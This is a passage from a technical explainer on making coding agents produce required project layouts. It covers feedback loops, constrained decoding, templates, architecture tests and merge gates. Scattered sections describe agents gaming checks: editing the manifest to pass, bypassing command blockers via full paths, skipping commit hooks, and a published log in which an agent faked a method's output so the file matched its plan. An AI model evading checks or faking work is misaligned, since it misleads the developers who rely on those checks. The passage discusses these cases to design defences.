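Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when given feedback. It preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. A loop that uses a model to choose between two drafts could therefore discard the repair.

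The wording of a self-correction request can also matter. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared "Please re-answer" with a request to find problems in the answer and improve it, using competition mathematics. "Please re-answer" gave better results, and independent samples did better than either.

A coding agent has an advantage over the models in these studies because it can inspect the disk. Listing the directories and comparing them with the prompt gives it an outside check, if it reads the listing correctly.

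### When models don't use correct feedback

Accurate feedback helps only if the model acts on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

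Every model improved for the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models ended 15 to 25% short of that score. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the lasting errors occurred because models failed to use clear feedback, not because the feedback was poor. Overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter did not explain this failure.

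More detailed feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 percentage points more than with feedback that only marked its answers wrong. DeepSeek Coder v2 also improved as its feedback became more specific.

Feedback about layout is easier to use in one respect, because it can state the whole fix, as in "Create `migrations`." Moving database queries out of the routes requires more reasoning, so a model is more likely to fail to apply feedback about it.

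Something similar happens with code. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models repaired software that failed to build after a move to a different type of processor, receiving new build logs after each round. Most models improved over the rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically changed files only in the first round and then rechecked the same files without editing them, so the later logs helped it little. A developer can detect this by checking whether any files changed between rounds. If none did, sending the same report again is unlikely to help.

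### How long to keep going

Long loops have their own risks. Wang-Lin and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of extended tasks. Laban and colleagues found that most models often made a critical mistake and never recovered from it. Orlanski and colleagues found that as models repeatedly extended their own code, it became less correct and more verbose.

Kiecker and colleagues tested three models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) in six combinations of tool and dataset, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the achievable gain came in the first three or four rounds, and almost none came after five to seven. In an ordinary chat loop, the first repair raised the share of finished tasks by 267%, the second by 92% and the third by 12%. By the seventh, the increase was 1%.

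Kiecker and colleagues used inexpensive models and note that stronger ones may need fewer rounds. The curves had similar shapes for all three models within each tool but differed between tools, which suggests that feedback design affects the useful number of rounds more than model choice does. If `migrations` is still missing after three or four clear reports, another is unlikely to produce it, and the developer would do better to read the session log or create the directory by hand.

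## Do stricter output formats guarantee the requested files?

A feedback loop reports a missing path after the model has left it out. A strict output format can prevent the omission, because the software can stop a reply from ending until it has an entry for `migrations`. This guarantees which entries a finished reply contains, but not the code inside them.

### Five ways to hand over several files

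A model produces a single stream of text, so it needs a convention to mark each file's path, start and end. Files can go missing under any of the common conventions.

| Format | What the model writes | How a file can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with code blocks | A file name, then a block of code | The name is missing, or a code sample inside `README.md` ends the block early |
| Tagged pairs | A path and the file's full content, each between fixed tags | The model omits a closing tag |
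| JSON object | Paths as keys and file contents as strings | One unescaped quotation mark makes the whole reply unreadable |
| Edit blocks | The lines to replace and the new lines | The old lines don't match the file, so the software rejects the edit |
| Tool calls | One call per file, with its path and content | The agent stops before making the call or writes to the wrong directory |

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BAXBENCH*, used tagged pairs in a benchmark of 28 kinds of web back end, each written in 14 web frameworks. A file from the lending service would look like this in their format:

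```
<FILEPATH>
src/services/loans.py
</FILEPATH>
<CODE>
def lend_book(copy, member):
    ...
</CODE>
```

Only four of the 14 frameworks use this format. The prompts for the other ten require all the code to be in one file. The Django prompt lists 14 files to create, including `myapp/migrations/__init__.py`. The functional tests only contact the running server, so a reply that left out `myapp/tests.py` could still pass.

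A model using edit blocks can include a file but leave out some of its code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a post from the makers of the coding assistant Aider, describes GPT-4 Turbo replacing code with comments such as "…include original method body…". This happened in 12 of 89 tasks when the model used search-and-replace blocks. Aider reduced the problem by switching to unified diffs, a standard format for listing changed lines.

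With tool calls, the agent framework saves each file as soon as the model finishes the call for it. If the session ends early after seven files, those seven are still on disk. A JSON object that is cut off at the same point may yield no files.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the format. It needs a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply, and software can derive one from a JSON schema. Each new token then takes five steps:

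1. The software works out the current position in the grammar from the text so far.
2. It finds the tokens that the grammar permits next.
3. The model assigns probabilities as usual, and the software sets those of all other tokens to zero. This is called masking.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. This is called renormalising.
5. It draws a token at random according to the new probabilities and adds it to the text.

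Suppose the model has written entries for eight of the ten lending paths. It gives a probability of 0.60 to the closing brace `}`, 0.30 to a comma and 0.10 to a line break. The brace would end the object with two required entries missing, so the software masks it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.40. The comma rises to 0.75 and the line break to 0.25. If the software draws the line break, it masks the brace again at the next step, and the object can't close until all ten entries exist.

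Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, combine masking and renormalising in one formula. In simplified notation, for a token *s*:

```
P_C(s) = P(s) × 1[s is permitted] / Z
Z      = sum of P(s′) over all permitted tokens s′
```

Here *P* is the model's probability before masking, and *P*_C is the probability after masking. *Z* is the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is 0.40 in the example.

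### A schema for the lending service

A list of paths and contents can't represent an empty directory, and Git doesn't store one. The schema below therefore requires one file in each of the eight directories. Four of these files are `__init__.py` files, and the other four are placeholders.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "src/routes/__init__.py": {"type": "string"},
    "src/services/__init__.py": {"type": "string"},
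    "src/repositories/__init__.py": {"type": "string"},
    "src/models/__init__.py": {"type": "string"},
    "tests/unit/.gitkeep": {"type": "string"},
    "tests/integration/.gitkeep": {"type": "string"},
    "docs/.gitkeep": {"type": "string"},
    "migrations/.gitkeep": {"type": "string"},
    "README.md": {"type": "string"},
    "pyproject.toml": {"type": "string"},
    "other_files": {
      "type": "array",
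      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "path": {"type": "string"},
          "content": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["path", "content"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": [
    "src/routes/__init__.py", "src/services/__init__.py",
    "src/repositories/__init__.py", "src/models/__init__.py",
    "tests/unit/.gitkeep", "tests/integration/.gitkeep",
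    "docs/.gitkeep", "migrations/.gitkeep",
    "README.md", "pyproject.toml", "other_files"
  ],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `other_files` list holds the rest of the program, such as `src/services/loans.py`. If the software enforces this schema and generation finishes, the reply contains every required key. A short script can then write each entry to disk, creating all ten requested paths.

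The schema would also accept replies that the developer doesn't want:

- Every required file is an empty string and `other_files` is an empty list, so the project passes a presence check but contains no program.
- A file in `src/routes` contains a database query.
- A file in `src/services` imports from `src/routes`.
- `other_files` includes `src/repository/loans.py`, with the directory name in the singular.

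In the last case, the developer could restrict the permitted paths with a pattern. The others are harder to prevent because a JSON grammar treats a file's content as one string. The grammar requires the model to escape quotation marks and line breaks but doesn't parse the Python code inside the string. A minimum length would rule out empty strings, but a single comment could satisfy it.

### Truncated replies and unsupported schemas

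The guarantee applies only if generation finishes. Masking restricts which token comes next but doesn't raise the model's output limit. If the model reaches that limit partway through the lending service's seventh file, the closing brackets will be missing, and an ordinary JSON parser will reject the whole reply, including the six complete files. The developer's script should therefore check why generation stopped before parsing the reply.

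In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Truncation may partly explain the remaining failures. Generation can also get stuck if the model gives every permitted token a probability of zero, because there is then no token to draw.

Some decoding software supports only part of the JSON Schema language. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark that ran about 10,000 real schemas through six constrained decoding frameworks, partly to measure how much of the language each one covered. Providers also differ in the formats they can enforce. Lee and colleagues could enforce XML, Markdown and LaTeX on OpenAI's models, but only JSON on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The lending schema uses only basic features, so it is more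 likely to work. If a developer adds a rule that the software ignores, only a separate check of the finished reply would reveal a violation.

### Early evidence of a cost

In 2024, researchers began to dispute whether strict formats make answers worse. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models were less accurate when reasoning inside a JSON object than when reasoning freely. The tasks included school mathematics problems and puzzles that involved joining the last letters of several names. Dottxt, the company behind the constrained decoding library Outlines, replied the same year in *Say What You Mean*, arguing that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained settings was unfair.

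In another 2024 test, Paul Gauthier, Aider's developer, asked models to return code either in an ordinary Markdown block or inside JSON. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) reports the share of tasks passed, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% |

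One plausible reason for the losses is that code inside JSON looks unlike most of the code the model learned from, because the model has to write every line break as `\n` and put a backslash before every double quotation mark. Aider's earlier post *GPT code editing benchmarks* reports that more complex formats made GPT models write worse code and follow the format less reliably.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

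Developers who use constrained decoding usually also ask for JSON in the prompt, so either the request or the enforcement could cause the loss. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without enforcement, across ten models, four formats, and tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing.

For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. At least one of these two steps had a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone. Turning off enforcement would therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

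The accuracy loss had almost disappeared in the newer closed models. When the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Enforcing JSON did not lower average accuracy for any of the three. These models are small or fast versions from three companies, so they may not represent the leading models of December 2026.

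GPT-5.4 nano did much worse with formats other than JSON. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points when the software enforced an XML grammar. It wrote much shorter replies, some with a placeholder in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The placeholder was valid XML in the right field but didn't answer the problem, much like an empty function in a required file. The older GPT-5 nano didn't have this trouble with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model for JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

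Nguyen and colleagues explain why enforcement alone should do little harm. For a complete answer *Y* of *T* tokens that satisfies the constraint, the masked probability is:

```
P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)
```

Each *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by these values can't make a correct answer in the required format less likely. This holds only if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. In experiments on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, enforcement consistently matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format. Part of the gain came from ruling out impossible answers, such as a five-letter answer to a puzzle with four names.

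The argument doesn't apply to formats that limit how the model reasons. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can interfere with this and lead to a wrong answer in a valid format. A common remedy is to let the model draft freely and enforce the format afterwards. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), this raised the share of mathematics answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

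Drafting first would make the model write the lending service twice, once in the draft and again in JSON. Letting it plan the project in free text and write each file only once would require less output. Lee and colleagues also caution against applying their results to code generation, where a grammar can enforce correctness as well as presentation.

### When masking leads to the wrong code

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) shows how a constraint can push a model towards code that is valid but wrong. In its example, a programmer wants to compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model's first choice is `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct.

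Masking allows the first token, `matrix`, because other functions in the library begin with it. After `matrix_`, the model gives 99.59% of the probability to `rank`. The software masks that token, and the most likely one left is `power`, so the output is `matrix_power`, which does something else.

| Function | Valid in PyTorch 2.0 | Probability without masking | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
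| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

These numbers are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' formula, since the correct function became slightly more likely. But most of the invalid name's probability went to a name that was valid but wrong, so a check for valid names would no longer catch the error.

AdapTrack fixes this by sometimes discarding earlier tokens and choosing a different start when the constraint rules out most of what the model was likely to write next. In the example, the chance of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. The table shows first-attempt results for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. The first two rows are for naming the right TensorFlow function, and the last two are for writing short TypeScript programs that pass their tests.

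| Test | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 constructed function calls | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| 1,000 calls from real projects | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Masking helped with function names but not with whole programs. On MBPP, another model, StarCoder2 7B, scored 56.7% without a constraint and 52.1% with masking. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to the type checker behind the constraint, which sometimes rejected good code. The proof that masking does no harm assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer, so it does not hold when the checker wrongly rejects that answer.

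A file schema could cause a similar problem. Suppose the model starts a key with `migrations/` and is about to write `0001_create_tables.py`. At the top level, the lending schema permits only `.gitkeep` after that prefix, so the model might put the migration script in the placeholder file. The reply would match the schema, but no migration tool would look for the script there.

### Enforcing rules on the code itself

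In *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026), a constraint can be any function that scores a partial or finished program, not just a grammar. The software explores several continuations and drops those that break a constraint. The researchers first measured how often CodeLlama-7B broke each constraint on short Python tasks with the constraint given only in the prompt, and then enforced the constraints one at a time. Without enforcement, the model solved 32.3% of the tasks.

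| Rule | Broken when only in the prompt | Tasks solved when enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function name and number of arguments | 1.9% | 36.1% |
| Valid syntax | 2.4% | 34.0% |
| No comments | 4.1% | 32.8% |
| Valid types and syntax | 25.9% | 47.5% |
| Runs without errors | 39.6% | 47.1% |
| Passes the visible tests | 55.6% | 60.0% |

The rule about function names is the closest to a structural requirement, and the model rarely broke it even without enforcement. Enforcing it raised the share of tasks solved by 3.8 percentage points, but the share of programs that had broken it was only half as large, so chance or some other difference must explain part of the gain.

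Most of the improvement came from running tests on finished programs and rejecting those that failed, which resembles repeated sampling more than masking. The visible tests also counted towards the final score. The baseline is also uncertain. In a second experiment with a slightly different setup, the same model solved 49.6% of tasks without constraints and 59.2% with the best combination the search found, a gain of about 10 points instead of 28.

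Enforcement made a clearer difference for models that did not follow the output format. Mistral-7B kept adding explanations although the prompt asked for code only, and almost none of its replies were usable. With an enforced rule against explanations, it solved 33.7% of the tasks. But the rule was a crude one that required replies to start with `def` and banned capital letters after the first line, so a file in `src/models` could not have started with `class Loan`.

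A developer could also enforce dependency direction with a TreeCoder rule that rejects a forbidden import as soon as it appears in a file under `src/services`, although Princis and colleagues didn't test such a rule. TreeCoder requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, so it suits models that developers run themselves. Complex rules also slow generation, and checking types and syntax raised the average time per task from 2.3 to 27 seconds.

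### A format combined with other demands

Real prompts often ask for a format along with several other things. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested every combination of three output formats (free, JSON or XML), three assigned roles (none, generic developer or senior expert) and three levels of urgency (none, moderate or extreme). The extreme prompts described a production outage and a threatened job loss. Five OpenAI models attempted 164 short Python problems under each of the 27 combinations. The prompts requested the format, but nothing enforced it.

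The table shows the average share of problems solved with each format for the four models that don't reason before answering.

| Model | No format | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

JSON lowered the scores of the two GPT-4o models by nearly three points but made little difference to the GPT-4.1 models. XML, which wraps code in tags much as *BAXBENCH* does, hardly lowered scores and helped the older models.

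Jadhav and colleagues emphasise how the demands interact. They added up the separate effects of format, role and urgency, and compared that prediction with the result when all three were present. GPT-4o mini scored below the prediction in all eight combinations, by 7.6 points on average. The largest shortfall came with JSON, the expert role and moderate urgency, where it scored 73.2% instead of the predicted 85.4%.

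This is less serious than it sounds, because GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. The combined prompt mostly lost the improvements its parts had brought separately. GPT-4o also fell short of its predictions on average, but it never did worse with all three demands than with the plain prompt. The GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent shortfall.

The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, 88.6% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 88.1% when it asked for XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed format complements the model's hidden reasoning. However, the model solved at least 77% with every prompt that added at least one demand, including those that added only a role or urgency. The plain prompt may have produced replies that the researchers' software could not read correctly, in which case the gain has little to do with structured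 output.

### Whether current models need enforcement

Models have become much better at following a schema. In *ConCodeEval* (Kammakomati, Pimparkhede and colleagues, 2024), the schema was only in the prompt, and 62.8% of the JSON that Llama 3 70B wrote was valid. By April 2026, Singh and colleagues measured rates close to 100% when 21 models extracted information from text into JSON. The two studies used different schemas, and many of those in *ConCodeEval* had awkward numerical rules, so comparing their results gives only a rough measure of progress.

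| Model | Replies that fit the schema | Fields with the exact right value | Entirely correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 93.9% | 77.3% | 48.4% |

The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American". Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which also appears to have made Interfaze-Beta, one of the ranked models. Still, the gap between the columns is large for every model in the table, and enforcing the schema could raise only the first column to 100%.

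*BAXBENCH* asked for projects with several directories, but it used tagged pairs and tested models from early 2025 or before. None of these studies asked for a whole project in JSON, so they don't show how often a current model would leave out one of the ten lending keys, or whether writing a whole program inside JSON would make its code worse. A developer can avoid the risk of worse code by having the agent write files with tool calls and using a schema only for its closing message. The schema would make each of the ten paths a required key with a value of `true` or `false`. The agent would then have to give a value for `migrations`, but it could still write `true` for a directory that doesn't exist.

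## What can be enforced outside the model?

An agent that must report `true` or `false` for `migrations` can still report the wrong value. Ordinary software can create the `migrations` directory or reject a project that lacks it. These measures don't depend on the model following instructions, but each covers only some kinds of structural requirement.

### Starting from a template

The simplest measure is a script that creates the ten paths before the agent starts:

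```
for d in src/routes src/services src/repositories src/models \
         tests/unit tests/integration docs migrations
do
  mkdir -p "$d" && touch "$d/.gitkeep"
done
touch README.md pyproject.toml
```

Many developers keep a starting point like this as a template repository, a GitHub project that others copy to begin their own. Da Silva, Abbassi and colleagues (2026), in *GitHub Template Repositories*, found 14,780 active ones in five programming languages.

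A template can also set part of a file's content in advance. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), which builds test environments from open-source projects, uses vetted templates for its Dockerfiles (build instructions for containers). The model fills in only the placeholders, such as language versions and installation commands. A developer could do the same with `pyproject.toml` by setting the tool configuration in advance and leaving the dependencies for the model to fill in.

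A template guarantees that every path exists when the agent starts, but not when it finishes. In *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark for mobile apps, agents work in a prepared directory, but one of their eight tools deletes files. An agent could also leave the lending service's directories empty and write the whole program in `main.py`.

Da Silva and colleagues point out that a template can pass outdated dependencies and other flaws on to every project that starts from it. A template also fixes the layout before anyone knows what the program needs. The lending service might be easier to maintain with one directory for loans and another for members, but a four-layer template makes the agent less likely to choose that design.

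*CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates interactive teaching pages, has the model edit the closest match from a million earlier pages. It avoids this problem by generating the page from scratch if the match is poor. That fallback wouldn't help a team that needs ten exact paths, because it gives up the template's guarantee that they will exist.

### Planning every file before writing any

A plan can specify individual files as well as directories. The software asks the model for the content of one planned file at a time and saves each reply at its planned path. The model then can't skip or misname a file, although it can still return an empty function or code that doesn't fit the other files.

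Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, developed a more elaborate version. Their system, ZeroRepo, turns a short description of some software into a Repository Planning Graph, which records features, files, functions and the connections between them. It works in six steps:

1. The model selects features, with help from a catalogue of 1.5 million, and groups them into modules.
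2. It gives each module a directory.
3. It assigns every feature to a file.
4. It decides what data passes between modules, without creating any cycles.
5. It designs the functions and classes, writing their names, inputs, outputs and descriptions but only `pass` as the body.
6. It writes tests and code for each part, starting with the parts that others depend on. The software keeps only code that passes its tests.

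The files and interfaces therefore exist before any working code. Luo and colleagues tested ZeroRepo by having it recreate six well-known Python projects under disguised names, with 1,052 tasks based on the original tests.

| System | Model | Feature categories covered | Tests passed | Average number of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 272 |
| ZeroRepo | Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% | 389 |
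| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 33 |
| OpenHands | o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% | 10 |
| Original projects | None | | 81.0% | 345 |

The original projects scored only 81.0% because another model had to adapt each test to the names in the project, which introduced errors.

The two o3-mini rows show that the gain doesn't come from a stronger model. But ZeroRepo also has the feature catalogue and up to eight rounds of debugging per function, so the file plan may explain only part of the gain.

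The ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, don't settle this because neither removed only the file plan. Both used o3-mini on the project modelled on the machine learning library scikit-learn. Without the catalogue, ZeroRepo covered 87.2% of feature categories after 30 rounds of planning instead of 95.7%, but it reached 97.9% after 40, so the catalogue mainly saves time. Without the graph to guide its searches, the agent needed 13.3 steps instead of 6.2 to find the relevant code during integration testing, and 8.5 instead of 5.8 during debugging.

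ZeroRepo also chooses its own layout. For the lending service, a developer would have to replace steps 2 and 3 with the requested paths. Luo and colleagues did not test a user-supplied layout.

A file can match the plan without working as intended. In one of the logs that Luo and colleagues published, the agent had to write a class for symbolic mathematics with a method that expands an expression into a series. To "simulate" the expansion, the agent made the method return the original expression with a label and the requested order. The file, class and method all matched the plan, but the method didn't compute the series.

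Writing files separately can also make them fit together less well. In tests for *Athena* (2025), a system that generates iPhone apps, using a separate model call for each view (a screen or part of one) caused more errors than writing the whole app in one call, even when the model could see the code of the smaller views inside the one it was writing. The paper gives no error counts. In *RealBench*, by contrast, Qwen3-235B left out far less of a large project when it wrote one file at a time. Separate calls are probably most useful when a project is too long for one reply.

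### Restricting where the agent can write

Unlike a template, the agent framework can stop an agent from adding `src/utils` or a `Dockerfile` by checking the path each time the agent tries to write a file. If the permitted paths include `src/repositories` but not `src/repository`, the framework returns an error instead of writing a file to `src/repository`.

Frameworks already limit agents in similar ways. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that can give an agent only the tools on an allowed list. But restricting the file-writing tool achieves little if the agent also has a command line, because a copy command or a short Python script can create the same file. The operating system then has to enforce the restriction, for example through a container that lets the agent write only to certain directories.

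With that restriction in place, the developer knows the agent added nothing outside the permitted paths. The restriction can't make the agent create `migrations`, and it can't keep database queries out of `src/routes` while allowing other code there. It may also block a file the program turns out to need.

Write restrictions can also protect the checks. An agent that can edit the manifest could pass the check for a missing directory by deleting that directory's line. The agent should therefore have no write access to the manifest, the checking scripts or the developer's own tests.

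### Architecture tests

An architecture test is an automated test that examines how code is organised and fails if it breaks a design rule. ArchUnit provides such tests for Java, and Import Linter checks similar rules for Python. A simple version for the lending service could look like this:

```python
FORBIDDEN = {
    ("services", "routes"),
    ("repositories", "services"),
    ("repositories", "routes"),
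}

def test_layers():
    breaches = [
        (source, target)
        for source, target in find_imports("src")
        if (layer(source), layer(target)) in FORBIDDEN
    ]
    assert breaches == []
```

Here `find_imports` parses the code and returns pairs of files in which the first imports the second, and `layer` returns the directory a file belongs to. If `src/services/loans.py` imports from `src/routes`, the test fails and lists both files.

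If the test passes, the parser found no imports in a forbidden direction. Like any parser-based check, the test can miss modules that the program loads at runtime. To also stop routes from calling repositories directly, a developer has to add that pair to the list.

The same approach works for rules that forbid something. *ADK Arena* (2026) had GPT-5.4 write agents with various agent frameworks. Its validation step rejects any program that bypasses the assigned framework by calling OpenAI's service directly.

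Executable rules may also help the model while it works. Canedo cites CodeSpec, a system in which a model writes programs that check whether the required parts exist and are connected as specified, and how data flows between them. On complex tasks, the pass rate was 71.8% with these checks and 43.8% when the specification was given as text. The checks also gave the model repeated feedback, so some of the gain may come from more chances to correct its work.

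### Turning an instruction file into checks

Somebody has to write each architecture test, but many projects already state their rules in an instruction file. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns those rules into checks.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate statements and keeps the headings above each one, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. GPT-5.2 then rewrites each statement as a self-contained rule, sorts it into one of four types and generates a check. Developers can review, edit or disable the checks before using them.

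| Type of rule | Example | Enforcement | Checks in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Never run `npm run compile` | Blocks the command before it runs | 296 |
| Source code | Prefer `async/await` to `then` | Parses the code | 241 |
| Architecture, exact | `workbench` may contain only certain subdirectories | Examines paths and imports | 158 |
| Architecture, needing judgement | Do not use another component's storage keys | A model reads the code and issues a warning | 93 |

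The lending service's paths and dependency rule belong in the third group. A rule that lending decisions must be made in `src/services` belongs in the fourth, where a violation produces only a warning.

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 Python projects. A model wrote an AGENTS.md for each project, based on the project's existing documentation and settings. GPT-5.2 then attempted every task in three conditions, always with the AGENTS.md in its prompt. In two of them, it also received up to five rounds of feedback, from Claude Opus 4.5 as a reviewer in one and from ContextCov's checks in the other.

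| Feedback | Finished with no violations | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Model reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

Enforcing the rules raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%, but Sharma used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to measure compliance. The result shows that the agent could usually fix the violations these checks flagged. If a check implemented a rule incorrectly, however, code that passed the check but broke the rule would still count as compliant.

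The violations that remained with ContextCov all concerned source code rules, not architecture. That is encouraging for layout, but the evidence is limited because a bug fix in an established project rarely requires a new directory.

The reviewer's 50.3% is less reliable because Sharma reports the same figures (151 clean results out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations) for the reviewer's own verdicts on this code. The 50.3% may therefore come from those verdicts and not from the checks, in which case it can't be compared with the other two.

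Sharma does not report what share of the rules ContextCov could turn into checks. ContextCov generated 788 checks from the 665 statements in the 12 instruction files, but one statement can produce several checks. It generated only nine checks from the 12 statements in the scikit-learn file, so some of those statements probably produced none. According to the paper's abstract, 99.997% of more than 46,000 checks from 723 projects had valid syntax, but a check with valid syntax can still test the wrong thing.

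To find out how often the checks were wrong, Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, where they reported 5,435 possible violations. People inspected 384 of these reports and found 82.8% correct, so about one in six was a false alarm. The sample included only code that the checks had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many violations they missed.

Some false alarms result from ContextCov's design, which interprets vague rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as banning the agent from using npm, yarn or bun anywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm by adding an exception, while missed violations accumulate unnoticed.

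A false alarm could also lead an agent to change correct code, but overall the agent fixed slightly more bugs with ContextCov than without feedback. The difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but it would not be after a standard correction for three comparisons. With ContextCov, the agent fixed nine more of Django's 114 bugs than without feedback, but it fixed none of pylint's six, down from three. Pylint had the most checks of any project (135), but six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the drop.

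ContextCov also doesn't stop a determined agent from breaking the rules. It blocks commands by placing a substitute for a program such as `npm` where the shell will find it first, so an agent could bypass it by using the real program's full path. Sharma says the tool is meant for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes and is not a security barrier.

### Refusing work at commit or merge

A check enforces little if the agent can ignore its result. Git can run a script before every commit and cancel the commit if the script fails. This catches mistakes early, but an agent with command-line access can skip the script by adding an option to the commit command.

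A merge gate is harder to avoid because it runs on a server that the agent doesn't control. The server runs the required checks on each change the agent proposes, and a change that hasn't passed them can't enter the project's main branch unless someone with permission overrides the gate.

The developer has to decide whether each check should examine the whole project or only the changes. ContextCov's checks can do either. A check that examines only changes won't detect that the agent never created `migrations`, so a comparison with the manifest has to cover the whole project. But in an older project, applying every rule to all the code could block a harmless change. Across Sharma's 12 projects, checking all the code against every rule would raise 5,435 alarms, of which about 930 would be false if the sample is representative.

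*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses gates like these to build simulated environments for testing agents. An environment enters the collection only if its code loads without errors and contains the declared number of tools, and every tool runs with placeholder inputs. At an earlier stage, designs that still fail after a fixed number of retries go into quarantine for inspection.

A gate can refuse bad work but can't make the model produce good work. Suppose each attempt at the lending service meets all the structural requirements with probability *p*, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of four attempts passes is:

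```
1 − (1 − p)⁴
```

If *p* is 0.6, the developer has about a 97% chance of getting an acceptable project within four attempts. If *p* is 0.1, the chance is only 34%, even though the gate is equally strict. Both chances may be lower in practice, because attempts that start from the same faulty project aren't independent.

Code that passes structural checks can still fail its tests. Of the 265 patches that finished with no violations under ContextCov, 109 failed the project's tests. The merge gate for the lending service should therefore run the behaviour tests too.

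### The lending service from start to finish

A developer can combine these measures into one process. The script from the start of this section creates the ten paths and puts a placeholder file in each directory. The manifest and the checks are stored separately, where the agent can't change them.

The agent writes the program and then deletes the `.gitkeep` files to tidy up. Six of the eight directories contain other files by then, but the deletion leaves `migrations` and `tests/integration` empty. Git doesn't store empty directories, so both are missing when the checking software makes a fresh clone.

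The manifest check finds eight of the ten paths. The import check finds no forbidden imports, which is meaningful here because all four layers exist. The software then sends the agent one message:

```
The project is missing 2 of its 10 required paths:
  migrations
  tests/integration

The project needs both directories. The script that creates the database tables should go in migrations, and at least one test that borrows and returns a book through the web interface should go in tests/integration.

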